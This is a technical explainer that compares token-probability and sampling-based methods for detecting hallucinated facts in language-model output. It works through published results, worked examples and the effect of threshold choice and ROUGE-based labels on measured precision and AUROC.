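The two simplest scores are likelihood, which here means the negative log-probability of a token, and entropy. The other three, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) and Focus, are meant to correct token probabilities. Yeh and colleagues averaged each score over the tokens in an entity. The table shows the results with Llama-3-8B as the scoring model. Its last two columns convert precision and recall into counts for an average biography, with 18 hallucinated entities and 102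 correct ones.

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Entities flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 74 | 61 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 93 | 78 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 120 | 102 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 35 | 26 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 31 | 19 |

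Likelihood flags 62% of all entities and catches 74% of the hallucinated ones, slightly better than the 62% that random flagging at the same rate would catch on average. The AUROC of 0.57 is unlikely to be noise. With about 2,800 hallucinated entities, the AUROC of an uninformative signal would have a standard error of about 0.006, or somewhat more because entities in the same biography are not independent.

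Changing the scoring model made little difference. Likelihood's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 across the 17 models, and its precision never reached 20%. Moving from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters, raised AUROC only from 0.568 to 0.574. Phi-2, the smallest model at 2.7 billion parameters, did best on both likelihood and entropy. If false alarms came mainly from gaps in the scoring model's knowledge, larger models should produce fewer of them. More of the problem probably comes from uncertainty unrelated to facts.

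### Why the highest F1 can mean flagging everything

The precision and recall in the table depend on a threshold, which Yeh and colleagues chose for each score to maximise F1. This rule favours over-flagging when a signal is weak.

Suppose there are $n$ entities, of which $a$ are hallucinated, and a detector flags $c$ of them. If $t$ of the flags are right, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{a+c}$$

As with the film questions, the precision of a useless score is on average the prevalence $\pi$, so $t = \pi c$ and the expected F1 is

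$$\frac{2\pi c}{a+c}$$

The fraction $c/(a+c)$ gets larger as $c$ grows, so each extra flag raises the expected F1, however rare hallucinations are. The maximum comes at $c = n$, where everything is flagged. This is the proof by Lipton and colleagues in outline. Since $a = \pi n$, the F1 at that point is

$$\frac{2\pi n}{\pi n + n} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.15$, this is 0.30/1.15, or 0.261. CCP's reported F1 is exactly this on 16 of the 17 scoring models, with a precision of 0.150 and a recall of 1.0, the same result a detector would get by flagging everything.

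CCP is not a useless score, though. Its AUPRC on Llama-3-8B is 0.25, against 0.15 for guessing, so its most suspect entities are hallucinated more often than average. To see why the rule still ends at flagging everything, suppose a detector adds $m$ flags, of which $h$ are right. F1 rises from $2t/(a+c)$ to $2(t+h)/(a+c+m)$ if and only if

$$\frac{h}{m} > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Extra flags therefore raise F1 whenever their precision is above half the current F1. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for calibrated scores, the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1. For likelihood, that threshold is 14.5%, slightly below the 15% chance that an entity picked at random is hallucinated, so the rule would flag even an entity slightly less likely than average to be hallucinated.

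Yeh and colleagues describe phi-2 as the only one of the 17 models that avoids over-predicting with CCP. Its precision was 0.261 and its recall 0.27, which means about 19 flags per biography instead of 120. But its F1 was 0.266, only 0.005 above the F1 for flagging everything. Of the entities left unflagged, 13.0% were hallucinated, just below half the F1 (13.3%). If that share had been slightly higher, the rule would have flagged every entity.

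CCP's AUROC and AUPRC on the other models are close to those on phi-2, so some threshold would probably have given about 19 flags per biography on those models too. If so, the jump from 19 flags to 120 is due more to the choice of threshold than to the signal.

Likelihood is unstable in the same way, but less so. It flagged 56% of entities on Llama-3.1-8B and 73% on Llama-3.2-3B, while its F1 hardly changed (0.296 and 0.294).

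The incentive to flag everything grows as hallucinations become more common. A theorem by Lipton and colleagues implies that a group of entities should stay unflagged only if a hallucinated entity is less than $1-\pi$ times as likely as a correct one to belong to it, where $\pi$ is the prevalence of hallucinations. The limit is 0.85 at a prevalence of 15% and 0.70 at 30%, and a weak score is less likely to meet the lower limit. Consistent with this, when Yeh and colleagues divided the biographies by hallucination rate, recall for entropy and CCP rose much faster than precision as the rate increased. In the 54 biographies with a rate below 10%, all five scores had an F1 of only about 0.2.

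With a threshold chosen this way, whether an entity is flagged also depends on the other entities in the test. In an example by Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% chance of being positive is flagged if it is the most likely positive in its batch. In a large batch where all the others have a 50% chance, the threshold is about 33% and the same item is not flagged.

### Names, lists and the start of a sentence

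Changing the threshold would reduce false alarms, but correct names would still be among the first words flagged. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a biography of Taral Hicks that lists three of her films, *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. The films could come in any order, so several titles are plausible after "films such as", and each gets a fairly low probability. If the model chose only among these three films, without repeats and with equal probability, the first title would have a probability of 1/3, the second 1/2 and the third 1. The first would look most suspicious even though all three are correct.

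Rarity can have the same effect. A model may give a little-known surname or town a low probability because the name rarely appeared in its training data, and it may need several tokens of an unusual name before it can predict the rest of the spelling. Both would make a correct biography of an obscure person look less reliable.

Names do contain more errors than other words, which makes them harder to exclude. Yeh and colleagues counted hallucination rates by type of word:

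| Type of word | Share of all words | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Other nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 15.1% | 11.7% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |

(People's names were an exception, at 13.4%, probably because the prompt had already supplied the name of the subject.)

By these rates, a detector that ignored probabilities and simply flagged every noun, proper noun, adjective and number would flag 47% of words, and 32% of its flags would be right. About 22% of all words are hallucinated, judging from the separate rates for named entities and other words. A flag would therefore multiply the odds of hallucination by about 1.7, compared with 1.2 for likelihood at a similar recall. The comparison is rough because one figure is for words and the other is for entities, but part of speech seems to be at least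 as useful as token probability.

Likelihood flags are densest at the start of a sentence, where hallucinations are least common. The hallucination rate is 9% in the first six words, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six words. Likelihood's false positive rate is highest at the start and falls towards the end, while the share of hallucinations it misses rises. By the end of a sentence, the earlier words have narrowed the choices, so a false detail that fits them can look nearly certain.

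### Ignoring differences in wording

CCP is designed to remove harmless kinds of uncertainty before computing a score. Fadeeva and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty that are combined in a model's next-word distribution: which kind of fact to mention next, how to word it, and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about what the fact is should count as a warning.

Suppose a model has written "She studied painting", and at the last word its probabilities were 0.30 for "painting", 0.20 for "art", 0.10 for "acting" and 0.40 for "abroad". To compute CCP:

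1. Replace "painting" with each alternative.
2. Use a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, to compare each new version with the original.
3. Add up the probabilities of the words that keep the meaning, including the original word.
4. Divide by the total for words that either keep the meaning or contradict it. Leave out neutral alternatives, since they would have stated a different kind of fact.

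If the inference model accepts "art" as another wording, counts "acting" as a contradiction and treats "abroad" as neutral, the result is

$$\text{CCP} = \frac{0.30+0.20}{0.30+0.20+0.10} = 0.83$$

compared with a raw probability of 0.30. Fadeeva and colleagues set the value to 1 for function words such as "the" and multiply the values over all the words in a claim. In their own tests on biographies, CCP clearly improved on the simpler scores for seven models and four languages.

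CCP may have done so much worse in the tests by Yeh and colleagues because they scored much smaller units and used substitute models. Fadeeva and colleagues scored whole claims, using probabilities from the model that wrote them. A word gets a CCP of 1 whenever none of its likely alternatives contradicts it. A long claim will usually contain at least one word that scores below 1, but an entity of one or two words may well contain none. Many entities would then tie at 1, the least suspicious score, and any threshold would flag either all of them or none.

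The phi-2 figures fit this explanation. If the 85% of entities below the threshold were all tied, the AUROC would be about 0.568, close to the reported 0.571. Almost all of CCP's information was in the most suspect 15% of entities.

### Weighting words by their meaning

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* that words with little meaning can account for most of an answer's uncertainty. In the answer "density of an object", for example, the important word is "density", but "of" may have a much lower probability. When OPT-13B answered questions about short passages, most tokens had little influence on the meaning of an answer, and together these tokens contributed more uncertainty than the meaningful ones.

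SAR removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning changes, using a separate model that compares sentences. It multiplies the token's negative log-probability by the size of that change. A surprising "of" then counts for little because the sentence means nearly the same without it.

On biographies, SAR raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.67 and cut the false positive rate from 60% to 25%, but recall fell from 74% to 51%. For most types of word, SAR had the highest miss rate of the scores compared, and it was particularly weak on named entities. Yeh and colleagues trace this weakness to names with several tokens. Removing only "Santa" from "Santa Cruz" hardly changes the meaning of the sentence, so SAR treats "Santa" as unimportant. It treats "Cruz" the same way, so the whole name gets a low score.

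The improvement may also be partly due to the unit being scored. When Duan and colleagues scored whole answers on two sets of trivia and science questions, reweighting the tokens raised the average AUROC only from 0.675 to 0.678. Comparing several sampled answers, a separate part of their method, produced a larger gain. In the biographies, each function word is a separate item and nearly always correct, so moving function words down the ranking helps directly.

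### Focus

Focus, a 2023 method that combines several corrections, did best on all 17 scoring models. Yeh and colleagues' implementation has four steps.

It first uses a language-processing program to pick out keywords by their part of speech and by whether they belong to a name, date or similar expression. All other tokens score 0.

It then corrects for rarity. Each candidate's probability is multiplied by its inverse document frequency (IDF), a number that is higher for words found in fewer documents, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1:

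$$\hat{p}(v) = \frac{p(v)\,\text{idf}(v)}{\sum_{u} p(u)\,\text{idf}(u)}$$

Suppose a rare surname has a probability of 0.30 and an IDF of 8, and the other candidates share 0.70 with an IDF of 2. The surname's corrected probability is 2.4/(2.4 + 1.4), or 0.63. The formula above multiplies probability by rarity, so a rare word that the model wrote becomes less suspect. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, instead describes rarity as increasing the weight of a token's suspicion score.

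The third step adds two measures of uncertainty, both computed from the corrected probabilities:

$$h_i = -\log \hat{p}(x_i) + 2^{H_i}$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy in bits, and $2^{H_i}$ can be read as the effective number of choices. It is 1 if the model is certain and 3 if three words are equally likely.

Finally, Focus passes suspicion forward. It averages the scores of earlier tokens, weighted by how much attention the model pays to each of them when processing the current one, and adds 0.9 times this average to $h_i$. The purpose is to catch errors that look certain only because they follow from an earlier error. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, likelihood gave low scores to "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005", while Focus raised them because of the earlier words "Ukrainian club". Yeh and colleagues present this as a hallucination caught. (The best-known player of that name did join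 Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005, so the label may be wrong or may concern a namesake.)

With Llama-3-8B, Focus reached a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.66. It flagged 19% of correct entities, while likelihood flagged 60%. More than three in five of its flags were still wrong, many of them on names. Focus had a low miss rate but a high false positive rate for named entities, and the opposite for other words. In the Taral Hicks biography, for example, it flagged "American" and *A Bronx Tale*, both of which were correct. Passing suspicion forward from earlier words made misses rarer towards the end of a sentence but false alarms more common.

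The keyword filter probably accounts for a good part of the improvement, though Yeh and colleagues did not test it on its own. Since $2^{H_i}$ is never below 1, a keyword scores at least 1 even if the model is certain of it, while any other token scores 0. A name therefore ranks above a comma whatever their probabilities.

The advantage nearly disappears on whole answers, where this kind of filter can't help as much. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compares scores on twelve tasks, including summarisation, translation, question answering and mathematics. Focus averaged 0.392, plain perplexity 0.385 and CCP 0.332, where higher is better.

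### Looking for contradictions between candidates

A newer method, described in *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026), uses the idea behind CCP without the inference model. The paper illustrates it with a price of $1,699. After "$1,", the language model gives high probabilities to both "699" and "499". Only one can be right, so the uncertainty is about a fact. After "$1,699 with", the probability is split between "an" and "the", but that choice only affects the wording.

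Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC) uses word statistics from Wikipedia to detect whether candidate tokens contradict each other. For each candidate, it looks up the few tokens that most often appear directly before or after it. KTC treats candidates with many neighbours in common, such as "699" and "499", as contradictory because they can replace each other in a sentence. It gives candidates with few common neighbours a strong link, which marks them as not contradictory.

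The score combines these links with the model's probabilities. Let $\Pi$ be a diagonal matrix of the candidates' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, and let $L$ be the Laplacian of the links, a matrix that describes how strongly the candidates are connected. Then

$$M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2}\,e^{-\tau L}\,\Pi^{1/2}}{\text{Tr}\left(\Pi^{1/2}\,e^{-\tau L}\,\Pi^{1/2}\right)}, \qquad \text{KTC} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

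where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$ and $\tau$ sets how much the links matter. If all the candidates contradict each other, there are no links, $L$ is zero and $M$ equals $\Pi$. KTC is then the ordinary entropy of the candidates. If they are all strongly linked, $M$ has one dominant eigenvalue for large enough $\tau$, and the score is close to 0.

Dentan and colleagues tested KTC on 9,359 claims in four languages, from 698 hand-labelled texts by 16 models. They concentrated on the most suspect claims because users can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. Up to a recall of 20%, KTC's average precision was 78%, against 69% for CCP, though CCP had a slightly higher AUROC over the whole range. KTC added 5.6% to the time needed to generate the text, compared with 46% for a similarly accurate version of CCP running on a graphics processor. Dentan and colleagues left out Focus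 because it needs attention weights, which fast modern implementations don't provide.

The 78% isn't comparable to Focus's 38% on biographies because the claims are larger units than the entities, the prevalence of hallucinations may differ, and the 38% comes from a threshold that catches two-thirds of the hallucinations, while the 78% comes from one that catches at most a fifth. The contradiction test also adds less than the headline result might suggest. Over the full range of recall, KTC had an AUPRC of up to 0.476, compared with 0.452 for the same calculation with the links removed, which is ordinary entropy.

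## Short trivia answers

A short answer to a trivia question usually states one fact, often starting with the first word. A detector can therefore use the token probabilities at that position instead of averaging over all the names, commas and connecting words, as it might for a biography. These probabilities separate correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, about as well as methods that require the model to generate ten extra answers.

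### Confidence at the first token

Gabriel and Wang tested this in *The First Token Knows*. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding. The detector skips any spaces, punctuation or prefix such as "Answer:" and takes the model's probabilities at the next token. It keeps the 100 most probable candidates, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and computes

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \tilde{p}_i \log \tilde{p}_i, \qquad K = 100$$

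where $\tilde{p}_i$ are the rescaled probabilities. This first-token confidence is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. An even split between two tokens gives 0.85, and an even split between four gives 0.70. Low values are the suspicious ones.

The main comparison was with semantic agreement, which is the share of ten additional sampled answers that mean the same as the model's greedy answer. A second model groups the answers by meaning.

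Three models answered 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA without access to any documents. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, checked each answer against a list of accepted ones, and every answer it marked wrong counted as a hallucination.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Prevalence | AUROC, first token | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 73% | 0.887 | 0.874 |
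| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 25% | 75% | 0.842 | 0.775 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 81% | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 36% | 0.794 | 0.778 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 62% | 38% | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 48% | 0.772 | 0.741 |

First-token confidence has a mean AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement. The difference is statistically significant in only three of the six rows, so Gabriel and Wang describe their score as matching agreement rather than beating it. Both did better than asking the model to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100, which had a mean AUROC of 0.700.

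One answer can be as informative as eleven because sampling is partly a noisy way of measuring probabilities that the model has already computed. If each sample has a 60% chance of starting with a particular word, the share of ten samples that start with it has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Agreement on the first word alone had a mean AUROC of only 0.752. First-token confidence and semantic agreement are also strongly correlated, at 0.67 on average, and combining them raised AUROC by an average of only 0.021.

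Gabriel and Wang did not report precision or recall, but their AUROCs allow a rough estimate. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and a user sets the threshold to catch 80% of the wrong answers.

| Questions | Mean AUROC | Estimated false positive rate | Precision at the actual prevalence | Precision at 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.875 | 22% | 92% | 40% |
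| TriviaQA | 0.764 | 43% | 56% | 25% |

On PopQA, nearly all the flags would be right, partly because about three-quarters of the answers are wrong. If only 15% of the answers were wrong, as in the biographies, most of the flags from this fairly good signal would be false alarms. The same detector could therefore look worse on a model that answers more questions correctly.

### Why the first token is informative

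The first token of a short answer largely determines which person, place or thing the answer names. Suppose a model is asked who wrote a novel and gives "Charlotte" a probability of 0.40. Once it has written "Charlotte", it may give "Brontë" a probability of 0.98, whether or not Charlotte Brontë wrote the book, because the second token mostly completes the name. Averaging over the whole name would dilute the signal from the first token, as it did for "Leeds" in the earlier example.

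Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured token entropy in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Entropy was highest at the first answer token and then fell sharply. First-token entropy predicted errors nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens was a much worse predictor. Across 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the AUROC of first-token entropy ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85 on three sets of English questions.

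They also supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model write the rest. Counting only answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

One objection is that the supplied token gives the answer away. Someone who knows only that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues tested this on questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely candidates. They compared each correct start with an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and had a similar probability. The four models continued the correct start with lower entropy in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The hint is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although there were many exceptions.

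So high entropy at the first token can mean that the model has learned something about the correct answer but also gives substantial probability to others. In 43% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on these longer answers, the start of the correct answer was among the most likely candidates that together made up 95% of the probability. A flag at this position can't separate such an error from a case where the model has the same likely candidates but picks the correct one.

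### Later tokens in a hallucinated passage

The same pattern appears when models write from a source document. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of responses that labels the exact passages that contradict the source or add unsupported information. They recomputed the token probabilities for three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral, with roughly 1,400 to 1,950 hallucinated passages per model.

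Entropy and perplexity detected the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC close to 0.8 on all four models, but their AUROC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so most hallucinated tokens were almost undetectable from their probabilities.

This matters for any detector that scores every token. When hallucinated tokens at several positions are pooled, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs at each position, weighted by the number of tokens. For passages of seven tokens, with 0.80 at the first and, say, 0.52 at the other six, it is

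$$\frac{0.80 + 6 \times 0.52}{7} = 0.56$$

The 0.8 is less encouraging than it looks because Snel and Oh compared the first hallucinated tokens with correct tokens in general, including those in the middle of names and stock phrases. The first tokens of correct names or dates can also have high entropy, as the list of Taral Hicks's films showed, but Snel and Oh did not make a separate comparison with these. Detectability also varied greatly from one response to another. Trivia questions allow a fairer comparison because every score comes from the start of an answer, right or wrong.

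### Many wordings for one answer

A model may be able to answer a question correctly but have several ways to write the answer. These wordings split the probability, so each can look unlikely. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) called this *Surface Form Competition* and gave the example of "computer" and "PC", which can refer to the same thing but compete for probability as separate strings.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model gives a probability of 0.25 to each of these answers:

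- Paris
- It's Paris
- The capital is Paris
- France's capital is Paris

A second model gives a probability of 0.25 each to Paris, Rome, Madrid and London, so it is uncertain about the fact itself, unlike the first model.

| Measure | Four wordings | Four cities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Entropy over answers | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| First-token confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 |
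| Probability that the answer means Paris | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0 | 1.39 |

The two models have the same values in the first three rows, so any threshold on those measures treats the models alike. First-token confidence doesn't help because the four wordings each begin with a different token.

Perplexity adds another distortion because it depends on the answer's length. In the first model, only the first token is uncertain. If each word counts as one token and "'s" as another, "Paris" has a perplexity of 4.0, but "France's capital is Paris" has a perplexity of only 1.3. A threshold of 2 would flag the one-word answer and pass the other three, although all four are true and equally probable.

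Gabriel and Wang reduced this problem by telling the models to answer in as few words as possible. That instruction probably explains some of their good results, since it leaves fewer ways to start a correct answer. They suggest that longer and more varied answers may explain their score's smaller lead on TriviaQA.

Even one-word answers can vary in form. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives the examples of "Paris" and "paris", and "St" and "Saint". It deals with this variation by adding up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin the same answer. This requires a list of each answer's possible forms, which is easier to make in an experiment with known answers than in ordinary use.

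### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning, deals with this problem directly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They put two answers in the same group if a natural language inference model judges that each implies the other, given the question. With $c$ standing for a group and $s$ for an answer in it, the definition is

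$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

In an example from the paper, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94. Grouping the first two answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

A detector can't list every possible answer, so it estimates semantic entropy from a sample of answers. When Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83. The samples contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The samples therefore often disagreed even when the model was right, which could cause false alarms.

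The benefit can be larger for full sentences. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, with answers averaging 96 characters. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning.

Grouping can also separate answers that are both correct. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found a more general version of this problem in pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence. Inference models gave these pairs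 a mean similarity of only 0.29. Splitting such answers brings back the false alarms that grouping was supposed to remove. When they trained a model to recognise answers that state the same fact, the best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

Semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation, mainly because it typically needs five to ten answers per question, according to Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Semantic Entropy Probes*, proposes an approximation that takes less computation. Ten answers also require up to 45 pairwise comparisons, though these add little computation if the inference model is small and there are few groups. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to reach the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

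Researchers disagree about whether sampling several answers is worth the extra computation. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) added up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in one greedy answer. Over six models and three sets of questions, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.721, against 0.707 for the best version of semantic entropy with ten samples. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between methods that use several samples and a score combining the mean and maximum token entropy of one answer. The large gain Farquhar and colleagues reported was over a length-averaged entropy computed from sampled answers, which may be a weaker baseline than the total probability of a single greedy answer.

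### Where these results may not apply

Gabriel and Wang tested only short English answers from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Detection is harder on longer answers, even when they state the same fact. With the same model judging correctness, the score used by Aichberger and colleagues had an average AUROC of about 0.72 on short phrases but only 0.62 on full sentences. An answer with several facts would also need a score at the start of each fact, so a detector would first have to find where each one starts.

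Retrieved documents could also change the result. Soudani and colleagues found that even an irrelevant document lowered a model's uncertainty, but Gabriel and Wang did not test their score with documents in the prompt. They also used a Qwen model as the judge, which might have favoured answers from the smaller Qwen model.

Neither first-token confidence nor semantic entropy can reliably catch a falsehood that the model repeats with high probability. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that token entropy had an AUROC of just 0.52 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

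## Answers scored by word overlap

A detector's precision depends on how answers are labelled as hallucinated. In the trivia experiment, a second language model labelled them. Many other experiments use a simpler rule that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress*, by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, compares the two methods. On one set of 3,610 questions, the overlap rule labelled 92% of Mistral-7B's answers as hallucinated, while a language-model judge labelled 61%. A detector that flagged every answer would therefore have a precision of 92% under the overlap rule and 61% under the judge.

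### How the overlap rule works

The rule uses ROUGE-L, a score originally designed for assessing summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If this sequence has $\ell$ words, the reference has $m$ and the answer has $n$, the usual version of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

This is the F1 of the share of the answer's words that match the reference ($\ell/n$) and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer ($\ell/m$). Janiak and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it scored below 0.3, the same cut-off that Li and colleagues used for word overlap in the film experiment.

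In one of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The model's answer has 12 words and shares one with the reference, so its score is 2/13, or 0.15. The rule labels it hallucinated, although "1813" alone would have scored 1.

The rule rejects correct answers longer than five words when the reference is one word, and longer than 11 words when it is two. These limits matter because most reference answers in common question sets have only one or two words, according to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025).

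The rule can also accept a wrong answer. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model writes "23 episodes", half the words match, so the score is 0.5. But Janiak and colleagues found that the most frequent error was rejecting correct answers for being wordy. They had told the models to answer as briefly as possible, but the models often didn't.

### Checking the labels against people

Janiak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. GPT-4o mini labeled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as hallucinations.

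To test the labels, three people assessed each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The counts in the last two columns are inferred from the published scores, which fit a sample with 70 hallucinated answers.

| Source of labels | Precision | Recall | Labelled hallucinated | Wrongly labelled hallucinated |
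|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 167 | 100 |
| Judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 91 | 24 |

Both methods found 67 of the 70 hallucinations, but ROUGE also rejected 100 of the 130 correct answers. These figures match the paper's abstract, which describes ROUGE as having high recall and "extremely low precision", but contradict a passage in the text that describes it as having "high precision" and missing many hallucinations.

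ROUGE probably does better on ordinary answers than on this sample, because the sample contained so many disagreements. Across all answers to the three question sets, the judge agreed with an average of 63% of ROUGE's hallucination labels for Mistral and 73% for Llama, which still leaves more than a quarter of the labels in dispute for each model.

Adding examples to the prompt gives further evidence that ROUGE partly measures format. When the prompt included five questions with short answers, the share of Mistral's NQ-Open answers that ROUGE counted as correct rose from 8% to 21%. The share that the judge counted as correct fell slightly, from 39% to 36%. The examples seem to have made the answers shorter without making them more accurate.

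### What the labels do to perplexity

The next table shows the AUROC of perplexity and of answer length alone, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Questions | Perplexity, ROUGE labels | Perplexity, judge labels | Length, ROUGE labels | Length, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | NQ-Open | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| Llama | SQuAD | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.777 | 0.622 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
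| Mistral | NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Mistral | SQuAD | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.860 | 0.624 |
| Mistral | TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.627 | 0.929 | 0.673 |

On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, perplexity's score falls from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of about 31%. Janiak and colleagues report 45.9% because they divided the difference by the lower score. Both percentages are measured from zero, but guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrinks from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

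The effect depends on the model. For Llama, perplexity performs about the same on two question sets and better on TriviaQA. *The Alignment Tax* also found that replacing overlap labels with a judge's on 790 questions made little difference to one uncertainty score, whose AUROC rose from 0.571 to 0.599. The share of answers labelled correct rose much more, from 26% to 55%, partly because the overlap rule had left many answers undecided.

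The meaning of the 0.852 is also somewhat uncertain. Janiak and colleagues report no AUROC below 0.5, even for scores that are close to useless, so they may have read each score in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. Mistral's perplexity tends to fall as its answers get longer (the correlation is −0.42), while ROUGE tends to label long answers as hallucinated, so low perplexity would predict the hallucinated label. The AUPRC of 0.664 in the same row is also puzzling, because at a prevalence of 92% even the worst possible ranking of hallucinated answers would score about 0.78.

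If the direction was reversed, an ordinary detector that flags high perplexity would have an AUROC of 0.148 with ROUGE labels. This is plausible because a one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, can have a higher perplexity than a full sentence stating the same fact.

### How length connects the label to the score

Suppose a model gives 500 short answers and 500 long ones, and 300 answers in each group are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness. Now suppose an overlap rule labels the short answers accurately but labels every long answer as hallucinated. The rule produces 700 hallucination labels when there are only 400 hallucinations, and all 300 answers it labels correct are short.

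| Detector | AUROC, true labels | AUROC, overlap labels | Precision, true labels | Precision, overlap labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the wrong answers | 1.00 | 0.79 | 100% | 100% |
| Flags long answers | 0.50 | 0.86 | 40% | 100% |
| Flags short answers | 0.50 | 0.14 | 40% | 40% |

Bad labels can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is. In this example, a detector that only measures length even scores higher than one that makes no mistakes.

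Random labelling errors would not do this. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled correct that are really hallucinated, and $b$ the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are really correct. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's score, a result proved by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{Measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{True AUROC} - 0.5)(1 - a - b)$$

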